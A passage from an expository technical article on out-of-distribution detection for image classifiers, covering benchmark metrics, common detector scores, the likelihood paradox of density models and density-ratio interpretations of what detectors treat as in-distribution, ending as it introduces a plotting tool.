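# Visualising what out-of-distribution detectors treat as in-distribution

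## What does an out-of-distribution detector compute?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they have no label for "none of these". If a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle is given a photograph of a house number, it still returns one of its ten labels, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%. A detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a score. If the score is too low, the system can withhold its prediction or pass the case to a person, which matters most in uses such as medical diagnosis and driving.

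A detector's score does not show which features of an image produced it. A photograph of a dog may score high because of the dog, the grass behind it, or some regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. To visualise what a detector treats as in-distribution, one generates images that score high, or changes an image until the detector's decision flips, and examines the result. Interpreting these images requires knowing which quantity the score measures, and that quantity varies a good deal between detectors.

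### The task and the threshold

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. The detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, with higher values meaning more in-distribution. It accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold, and rejects it otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) states the rule in this form and follows the usual practice of choosing $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution data, typically 95%. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires no out-of-distribution data.

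The sign of the score is a convention, and sources differ on it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, and *Detectors*, the reference page of the PyTorch-OOD software library, both use higher scores to mean *out*-of-distribution. A formula copied from either must be negated before it fits the rule above.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work of what makes a distribution "other", and proposed one. Under their definition, for every fraction $\delta$ below one, some region of the space of inputs and labels must hold more than $\delta$ of the other distribution's probability and effectively none of the training distribution's. In benchmarks, this amounts to choosing a second dataset whose classes do not overlap with those of the first.

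### New content and new appearance

In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. Let $P(X)$ be the distribution of inputs and $P(Y)$ that of labels. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y)$, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given sketches of dogs. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, usually because a new class appears, and it also changes $P(X)$, since a new kind of object looks different. This asymmetry causes much of the difficulty in interpreting detectors, because a score can detect a new class by responding to a change in appearance that merely accompanies it.

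Most researchers want detectors to catch semantic shift and ignore covariate shift, because a good classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Zhang and colleagues call this full-spectrum detection, where blurred or restyled images of known classes count as in-distribution. They report that this setting is a significant challenge for all current methods. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where one may want a cautious model that rejects anything unlike its training images, whatever the class.

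The standard test sets mix the two shifts. A common in-distribution set is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Zhang and colleagues pair it with "near" sets, which also show specific objects, and "far" sets of digits, textures and scenes. They note that images in the far sets differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics. So a detector that rejects house numbers may be responding to the absence of animals and vehicles or to the flat colours and sharp edges of printed digits, and the test result would be the same in either case.

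### How benchmarks keep score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two most common measures in the literature. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one, so an uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the noise that received 91% confidence still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

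The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass the detector when the threshold $\lambda$ is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Lower is better. This definition assumes that "positive" means in-distribution, but Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ on this. If "positive" means out-of-distribution, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, so the threshold depends on the out-of-distribution set. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

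Detectors can also rank differently on the two figures. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores on one CIFAR-10 network, with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the out-of-distribution data. The paper's own score had the better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%) but the worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). A detector with a respectable AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a well-known detector that reached 89.90% AUROC on the same pair of datasets but accepted 50.92% of the house numbers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10.

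### Five common scores

Most detectors in use are added to an existing network. PyTorch-OOD groups more than thirty of them by type of method and lists what each takes as input: the network's final outputs, its internal features, several layers together, or the image and the whole model. Some older detectors instead fit a probability density directly to the training images, but this density can be higher for out-of-distribution images than for the training images. Five scores recur throughout the literature on visualisation. Below, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ are the logits, the raw numbers that a classifier computes for its $K$ classes before turning them into probabilities, and $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector in the penultimate layer, from which the network computes the logits.

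**Maximum softmax probability** is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced, the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on the gaps between logits.

**ODIN**, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to the baseline. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and it first nudges the image in the direction that raises its own score:

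$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(\tilde x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\tilde x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x;T)\big),$$

where $p_i(x;T)$ is the softmax probability at temperature $T$. Liang and colleagues show that at large $T$ (they used values up to 1,000) the score depends almost entirely on the average amount by which the top logit exceeds the rest. The nudge helps because in-distribution images tend to have larger gradients, so the same small step lifts their scores further. On one CIFAR-10 network the combination cut the share of accepted Tiny ImageNet crops from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues had tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 held-out images from each foreign dataset, which is help that a deployed detector would not get, although they also report that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant.

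**The energy score** of Liu and colleagues is the log of the summed exponentiated logits. With the sign set so that higher means in-distribution, and at temperature 1,

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}.$$

The energy score is related to the baseline by $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number with almost the same maximum softmax probability (1.0 and 0.99) but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

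**The Mahalanobis score**, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for this purpose, leaves the logits aside. It treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ common to all classes, both estimated from labelled training images, and measures the distance to the nearest mean:

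$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c\; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance gives deviations more weight in directions where the training features hardly vary. Papers use the name "Mahalanobis detector" for several different computations. The full version by Lee and colleagues adds an input perturbation like ODIN's and a weighted sum of scores from many layers, including early ones. At the 95% setting, with a CIFAR-10 network tested on images of house numbers, the plain formula rejected 54.51% of those images and the full version rejected 96.42%. Anyone visualising the detector has to specify which version they mean, because early layers respond to different properties of an image than late ones do.

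**The nearest-neighbour score** drops the Gaussian assumption, which Sun and colleagues tested on their features and rejected. They scale each feature vector to length one, $z(x) = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, store these vectors for the whole training set, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. The scaling removes the length of the feature vector, so that only its direction counts.

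Sun and colleagues ran all five detectors on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of foreign images accepted, for three of their five test sets and the average over all five.

| Score | Taken from the network | House numbers (SVHN) | Textures | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | logits | 59.66 | 66.45 | 62.46 | 57.67 |
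| ODIN | logits and input gradient | 53.78 | 55.59 | 43.40 | 38.43 |
| Energy | logits | 54.41 | 55.23 | 42.77 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 9.24 | 23.21 | 83.50 | 37.94 |
| Nearest neighbour | normalised features | 27.97 | 26.74 | 47.84 | 29.15 |

The energy and Mahalanobis detectors have similar averages but fail on different kinds of images, as the columns before the averages show. The energy score lets through more than half of the house numbers, compared with fewer than a tenth for the Mahalanobis score. On scenes, the Mahalanobis score lets through nearly twice as many images as the energy score.

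### Three inputs, two verdicts

A toy case shows how such a divergence arises even when two detectors use exactly the same numbers. Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and three images with these logits:

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax maximum | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 6.01 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 0.499 | 6.69 |
| (1, −4, −5) | 0.991 | 1.01 |

A clear picture of a cat might produce the logits (6, 1, 0). A picture containing both a cat and a dog might produce (6, 6, 0), with strong responses to both classes. With logits (1, −4, −5), the network responds weakly to every class, but cat leads by the same margins as in the clear cat picture. The softmax maximum depends only on these margins, so it is identical for those two images. The energy score is highest for the cat-and-dog image and far lower for the image with weak responses than for the other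 two.

With a softmax threshold of 0.9 and an energy threshold of 5, both detectors accept the clear cat. The softmax detector also accepts the weak image and rejects the cat-and-dog one, while the energy detector rejects the weak image and accepts the cat-and-dog one. ODIN without its nudge would give the same results as the softmax detector here, because the softmax cancels out the overall level of the logits at any temperature.

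The example also shows how much an AUROC depends on the choice of foreign data. Suppose that all in-distribution images have logits (6, 1, 0). If all foreign images have logits (6, 6, 0), the softmax maximum has an AUROC of 100% and the energy score has an AUROC of 0%. If the foreign images instead have logits (1, −4, −5), the energy score has an AUROC of 100%, and the softmax maximum has an AUROC of 50% because it is the same for every image.

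### Detectors without a classifier

In their original form, all five scores rely on a classifier that has learned the in-distribution classes, but recent detectors can work without one. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits detectors to the representations that large pretrained networks with frozen weights produce from unlabelled in-distribution data. It covers 59 pairings of a network with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language.

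One of their two detectors is a Mahalanobis score that ignores classes. It uses a single mean $\mu$ and a single covariance for the entire reference set, with a small constant added to the covariance's diagonal for stability. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model (a generative network that learns to remove noise) on the representations. For each input, it computes the squared slope of the learned log-density divided by its curvature, and checks how common that ratio is among in-distribution inputs. ReSCOPED therefore depends on the local shape of the data around each input, whereas the Mahalanobis score depends on the overall shape.

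Both detectors generally improved as the networks grew. Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3, an image network that learned without labels. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and the similar CIFAR-100 as the foreign one, the label-free Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.864 on the smallest size to 0.970 on the largest, and ReSCOPED's rose from 0.864 to 0.969. On two harder sets built around 200 ImageNet classes, the average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.005. In language, on a test with user requests of unfamiliar kinds, both reached about 0.90 with the largest Qwen3 model tested. Against house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell slightly with size, from 0.997 to 0.983.

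Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the representation improves. Their results support this for ranking performance with these two detectors on these datasets. The two detectors may still accept different inputs, since detectors with equal AUROCs can make quite different mistakes. In the label-free setting, a detector has no list of classes, and "in-distribution" means whatever the reference images happen to share in the network's representation. The score therefore does not show which class an accepted image resembles.

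### What there is to visualise

Behind any one verdict lie two objects that a picture could show. The first is the accepted set,

$$A_\lambda = \{x : S(x) \ge \lambda\},$$

all inputs whose score is at or above the threshold. It includes every image the detector would pass, most of which nobody has ever taken or drawn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the accepted set lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the test images are a thin scatter of points in it.

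The other object is the gradient $\nabla_x S(x)$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. It shows how to change each pixel to make the image more in-distribution according to the detector. ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector compute this gradient and take one small step along it. Many visualisation methods take a large number of steps and examine the resulting image.

These directions differ between scores as much as the detectors' decisions do. If $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, the energy score rises with logit $i$ at the rate $p_i$. For the clear cat at (6, 1, 0) the rates are 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, so increasing the cat logit keeps raising the score, without limit. The corresponding rates for the log of the softmax maximum are 0.009, −0.007 and −0.002. They are small because the probability is already close to its maximum of one. At (6, 6, 0) the energy score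 rises equally with the cat and dog logits, whereas the softmax maximum rises when one grows relative to the other. An image optimised to raise the energy score could therefore end up as a vivid mixture of animals, while one optimised to raise the softmax maximum would have to favour a single animal.

The Mahalanobis score reaches its maximum of zero when an image's features exactly equal a class mean, so maximising the score moves the features towards the average for a class. In the label-free version, the maximum is at the mean of the whole reference set, and there may be no real image with that representation.

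An AUROC determines neither the set of images a detector accepts nor the gradients of its score. It compares scores on images from two datasets, so one could change the detector's behaviour on every other image, even adding whole families of nonsense to the accepted set, without changing the AUROC. Two detectors can also rank the same test images in the same order while their gradients at each image point to entirely different changes, one towards a sharper outline of the animal and the other towards a faint texture. More test sets narrow the possibilities somewhat, as the columns for house numbers and scenes did above, but each new set tests only the kind of image that someone thought to collect.

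## In what sense does a detector hold a model of semantics?

The most direct way to build a detector is to learn the probability density of the training images and reject any image whose density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while SVHN house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

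Two other kinds of generative model showed the same reversal, as did other pairs of datasets, such as clothing and handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models did not help. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the reversal independently, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats it as an open problem. The highest likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues found, at 0.589 bits per dimension, belonged to images of a single colour, so visualising this detector by searching for its highest-likelihood image would probably produce a blank square.

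Several proposed fixes divide the density by a second density. This division led to the idea that a detector contains an implicit model of semantics, the content that determines what an image depicts.

### Why the density fails

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the reversal to simple statistics. SVHN's house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Moving any image's pixels towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood.

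Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reproduce the effect in one dimension. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this density perfectly. Foreign data come from a normal distribution with the same mean and a much smaller variance $\varepsilon^2$. The expected log-densities under the model are

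$$-\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 \quad\text{(training data)}, \qquad -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \quad\text{(foreign data)}.$$

The model has made no error in scoring the out-of-distribution data higher than the training data. The out-of-distribution data cluster near the peak of the density, while the training data are more spread out.

An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work covers the general case. For in-distribution data $P$, foreign data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

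$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits that distribution. The left side should be positive. If the foreign images have much lower entropy than the training images, the last two terms can outweigh the others and make the left side negative, however well the model fits the training images.

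Kim and Yoon checked this by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy without making their content any less like the training set. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, the AUROC of the plain likelihood approached 100%. They then replaced each image with pure noise, whose strength depended on how little the image resembled the training set, as measured by a separate pretrained network. Detection worked about as well as when they kept the images. The resemblance measure supplied some information about content, but the density model responded only to the amount of noise.

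There is a further objection to densities, which would apply even if entropies were equal. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on the coordinates in which one writes the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the images, the density changes according to

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

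Re-encoding an image without losing information may still change how its density ranks against that of other images. For almost any ranking, there is an encoding in which density produces it. The pixel grid is one of many possible encodings, and nobody chose it to make density track meaning. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

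### The density ratio as a semantic score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, a different group from the developers of OpenOOD, gave such ratios a probabilistic interpretation. They write the in-distribution density as

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,s(x)}{Z_{\text{in}}}.$$

The base distribution $p_{\text{base}}$ covers a broader range of images than the in-distribution data, and $Z_{\text{in}}$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. The positive function $s(x)$, the semantic score, raises the density of images whose content fits the in-distribution data and lowers that of the rest. Rearranging gives

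$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

Dividing $s$ by its integral $Z_s = \int s(x)\,dx$ gives a density $p_s(x) = s(x)/Z_s$, which Zhang and colleagues call the semantic distribution. A detector that ranks images by the density ratio therefore ranks them by $p_s$, and in this sense it holds a model of semantics, whether or not its designers had such a distribution in mind. The factorisation can also be used in reverse, by sampling from a base model weighted by a detector to draw what the detector treats as in-distribution.

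Estimating the ratio does not require a generative model. One labels in-distribution images $y=1$ and base images $y=0$, shows a binary classifier equal numbers of each, and trains it to predict the label. By Bayes' rule, with both labels equally likely,

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = \frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)} = \frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)}.$$

If the trained classifier gives an image an 80% probability of being in-distribution, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This procedure, called class ratio estimation, gives the true ratio only if the classifier has learned the true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues take two precautions to bring the classifier's probabilities closer to the true ones.

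They mix the in-distribution images into the base set, because the ratio is undefined where the base density is zero. If a fraction $\pi$ of the base set consists of in-distribution images, a ratio $r$ becomes $r/((1-\pi)+\pi r)$. This still increases with $r$, so the ranking stays the same, but it cannot exceed $1/\pi$. They also add the same weak noise to both sets. The noise fills gaps in the base, but if only the base images were noisy, the classifier could separate the sets by noise level and learn nothing about their content.

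### Local and universal bases

What remains in $s$ depends on what the base already covers. Zhang and colleagues sort earlier methods into two groups by their base. A local base covers any image whose small neighbourhoods of pixels look natural, whether or not the whole image depicts anything. The image formats PNG and FLIF behave like local models, because they predict each pixel from its neighbours and the compressed file's length approximates a negative log-likelihood. A universal base covers all ordinary images in some domain, which in practice means a large and varied photo collection.

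To build a local base without training a model, they cropped pieces from the in-distribution images and enlarged them to full size. For the universal base they used 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after removing classes that appear in CIFAR and in some of the other test sets. The table gives the resulting AUROCs in per cent.

| In-distribution | Foreign images | Local base | Universal base |
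|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 37.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 58.3 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 95.0 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 38.5 | 90.5 |

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the most informative, because the two sets look alike and differ mainly in which objects they show. The detector scores 54.7% with the local base, barely above chance, and 85.9% with the universal base. On scenes, the detector with the local base does worse than chance, ranking most of them as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images.

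These results do not refute local bases in general. Zhang and colleagues suspect that enlarged crops are a poor substitute for a real local model, and this seems right. A classifier could tell an enlarged crop from a whole image by its blur or cut-off objects, neither of which helps separate horses from tulips. The universal base had an advantage because both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of Tiny Images. The base therefore shares their image size and origin, so these cues largely cancel in the ratio.

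### Four kinds of image

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the base. Suppose there are only four kinds of image, and the in-distribution data are mostly horses. Base A is a collection of farm photographs, many of them showing cows in fields, and base B is a collection of street photographs. The table gives the share of each kind in the three collections and the two ratios.

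| Image | In-distribution | Base A | Ratio to A | Base B | Ratio to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on grass | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Horse indoors | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Cow on grass | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Car on road | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.025 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the detector built on base A accepts cars and rejects cows, and the one built on base B does the opposite. Both detectors have the same in-distribution data and compute their ratios correctly.

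The frequencies of individual features explain the swap. Horses appear in 90% of the in-distribution images and 25% of base A, so being a horse counts strongly in an image's favour. Grass appears in 88% of the in-distribution images and 90% of base A, so on its own it counts for almost nothing. Only 15% of images in base B contain grass, so there it becomes good evidence that an image is in-distribution, which raises the cow's score. A visualisation of the second detector that showed a green field would correctly depict that detector's semantic score, even though no person would define a horse by the presence of a field.

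The normalised semantic distributions also differ. Dividing each column of ratios by its sum gives the car 6% under base A and about 0.1% under base B. So the phrase "the semantics of the in-distribution data" is incomplete unless one names the base.

### Semantics as what the proxy lacks

Zhang and Wischik accept this dependence and build it into their definition of semantics. They treat detection as a hypothesis test of whether an image came from $p_{\text{in}}$ or from some foreign distribution $p_{\text{out}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is the best possible score, because it lets through the fewest foreign images at any fixed rate of wrongly rejected in-distribution ones. Since nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ in advance, a detector has to use a stand-in, which they call an out-of-distribution proxy. They then define the semantics of the in-distribution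 data as "those features that are absent in" the proxy.

In this framework, several seemingly unrelated repairs each amount to a choice of proxy. A plain density corresponds to a constant proxy. Correcting the density for how well an image compresses uses a compressor as the proxy, and taking a ratio to a model of general photographs uses that model. The choice greatly affects how well a detector separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Kim and Yoon cite AUROCs below 10% for plain density. Zhang and colleagues list 75.4% for Glow corrected by PNG compression, 95.0% with the stronger compressor FLIF, and 93.9% with a model of Tiny Images as the proxy.

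For language models, the proxy is easy to obtain. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the original pretrained model as the proxy and its finetuned version as the in-distribution model. With posts from internet newsgroups as in-distribution data and short film-review sentences as foreign data, the likelihood from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that it was almost always higher for the foreign sentences. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods reached 100%. Older methods also score above 97% on this easy task, but the jump from 0.8% shows how much the second model contributes.

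The framework also explains the original failure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training images from uniform noise. Natural images differ from noise mainly in being smoother. House numbers are smoother than photographs of animals, and a blank square is smoother still, which matches the order of the likelihoods Nalisnick and colleagues measured.

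"Absent" is too strong a word for defining semantics, though, because the ratio responds to features that are rarer in the proxy. In the four-image example, every kind of image occurs in both bases, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately included the in-distribution images in theirs. The optimality result holds only when the foreign images come from the proxy. If they come from base B and the detector uses base A, its AUROC in the example is about 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the ratio to B.

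A more serious difficulty is that the features a proxy lacks may have little to do with content. Bitterwolf and colleagues designed an experiment to compare training methods, but it also tests this possibility. They trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. They compared it with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that had seen no foreign images and used its maximum softmax probability as the score. The table gives the percentage of each foreign set that the detector accepts at the 95% setting, where an uninformative score would accept 95%.

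| Detector | OpenImages | House numbers | Faces (CelebA) | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against OpenImages | 0.00 | 6.21 | 8.68 | 65.77 | 83.79 |
| Ordinary classifier | 63.71 | 47.87 | 76.00 | 53.44 | 60.43 |
| Both combined | 0.45 | 13.15 | 26.93 | 49.78 | 59.96 |

The binary classifier separates CIFAR-10 from new OpenImages pictures perfectly. It has learned features that the proxy lacks, so by Zhang and Wischik's definition it has learned the semantics of CIFAR-10. Yet it accepts 83.79% of CIFAR-100, far more than the ordinary classifier does. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, a binary classifier of the same kind accepted 96.50% of CIFAR-10, which is slightly worse than a detector with no information would do.

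The features the binary classifier relies on must therefore be common in CIFAR-100, whose objects are different. The classifier also does badly on Tiny Images, and the three datasets have a common origin, so the shared features could be image size, processing or the framing of a single central object. Any of these could explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. It does show that a nearly perfect estimate of the wrong ratio can capture less about objects than a classifier that was never trained on the proxy. The better result that Zhang and colleagues obtained with Tiny Images as the base fits this explanation, although they used a different network and reported AUROC.

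The definition is coherent and correctly describes what a ratio detector computes. But it departs from the everyday meaning of "semantics" whenever the proxy differs from the in-distribution data in more than content. For the score to capture content, the proxy has to match the in-distribution data in everything else.

### Detectors with no stated base

When a score is computed from an ordinary classifier, its designers never specify a base. The classifier learned only to separate its own classes from one another, a task that involves no broader population of images. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the risk with a thought experiment in which someone labels handwritten digits only by whether the hundredth pixel is black. A classifier can learn these labels perfectly without learning anything about digits, and a score computed from it would hold no model of digits either. *Out-of-Distribution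 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broader form of this complaint in its title.

Zhang and Wischik try to extend their framework to these detectors by working backwards. Take a detector that rejects images when the entropy $H(y(x))$ of the predicted class probabilities is high. It gives the same ranking as a density ratio with the proxy

$$p_{\text{out}}^{\text{proxy}}(x) \propto e^{H(y(x))}\,p_{\text{in}}(x).$$

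They remark that they know of no work on what this distribution looks like, but much can be inferred from the formula. With ten classes, $e^{H}$ lies between 1 and 10, so the proxy is the in-distribution data with up to ten times more weight on images whose class is ambiguous. Where the in-distribution density is practically zero, as it should be for house numbers, the proxy density is practically zero too. For such a detector, "semantics" would mean belonging clearly to one class. One can divide $p_{\text{in}}$ by any positive score and call the result a proxy, provided that the result has a finite integral, so the existence of a proxy is not evidence that the detector works.

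The Mahalanobis score fits more naturally. It is the logarithm of a Gaussian density in the network's feature space, up to constants, so its implicit base is flat in that space. Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies here too, because they extend their argument to learned features. A base that is flat in one network's features is not flat in another's, and neither is guaranteed to correspond to a sensible population of images.

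Detectors that see foreign images during training are in a better position. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that if one finetunes the energy score to be high on the training data and low on a set of outliers, the ideal result ranks images exactly as the ratio of the two densities does. The outliers are then the base. For Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all $K$ classes on outliers, the ideal maximum softmax probability is

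$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,\text{in}) - \tfrac1K\right] + \tfrac1K.$$

The first factor comes from the density ratio, and the bracketed term measures how clearly the image belongs to a single class. A visualisation of this detector would mix the two, so an image could score lower because it is out-of-distribution or because it shows an animal whose class is unclear.

### Splitting the image

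*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a score that resembles the semantic score but rests on a different assumption, that each image consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently. The method perturbs training images to destroy the semantic part and keep the background, fits a second model to the perturbed images, and scores images by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods.

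Zhang and colleagues place this method outside their framework, because their $s(x)$ is a function of the whole image. Zhang and Wischik bring it inside theirs. Because the two parts are independent, the ratio for the whole image is a product,

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x)} = r(x_S)\,r(x_B),$$

where $r(x_S)$ and $r(x_B)$ are the density ratios of the semantic part and the background. If the perturbation leaves the background distribution unchanged, $r(x_B)$ is about 1, and the ratio for the whole image is about equal to the ratio for the semantic part.

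Both positions are partly right. The detector computes an ordinary density ratio, but reading that ratio as a score for one part of the image requires independence and an unchanged background. The four-image example violates these conditions. If the ratio measured only the animal, a horse would score the same on grass as indoors, but the ratios are 4 and 2 with base A and 16 and 2 with base B. The general semantic score applies to the image as a whole, so it gives a visualisation no basis for marking one region as the image's semantics.

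### Scores that cannot be normalised

The semantic distribution $p_s$ exists only if the integral of $s$ is finite, and this can fail in very simple cases. Let the in-distribution data be normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the base normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = e^{x-1/2},$$

which grows without limit as $x$ increases, so its integral is infinite. Detection is unaffected, because Zhang and colleagues need only the ranking and never compute the constant. Real pixel values also lie in a bounded range, where any bounded score has a finite integral.

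Even then, the semantic distribution $p_s$ depends on how the images are encoded, because the integral that normalises the ratio changes with the encoding even though the ratio doesn't. Two people who sampled from $p_s$ using the same detector, one in pixels and the other in an invertible re-encoding, would generally get different collections of pictures.

A high ratio also does not mean that an image is typical of the training data. In the example, the ratio is about 1.6 at the in-distribution mean of 1 and about 90 at $x = 5$, although only about three in 100,000 in-distribution points have values that high. An optimiser that follows the score upwards therefore passes through the data and continues beyond it.

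## What do we see when the score alone is plotted or maximised?

When inputs have only two features, the whole accepted set can be drawn by computing the score at every point of a grid and colouring each point by its score. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package built on this idea. The package plots detectors on three toy problems whose correct answers are obvious by eye.

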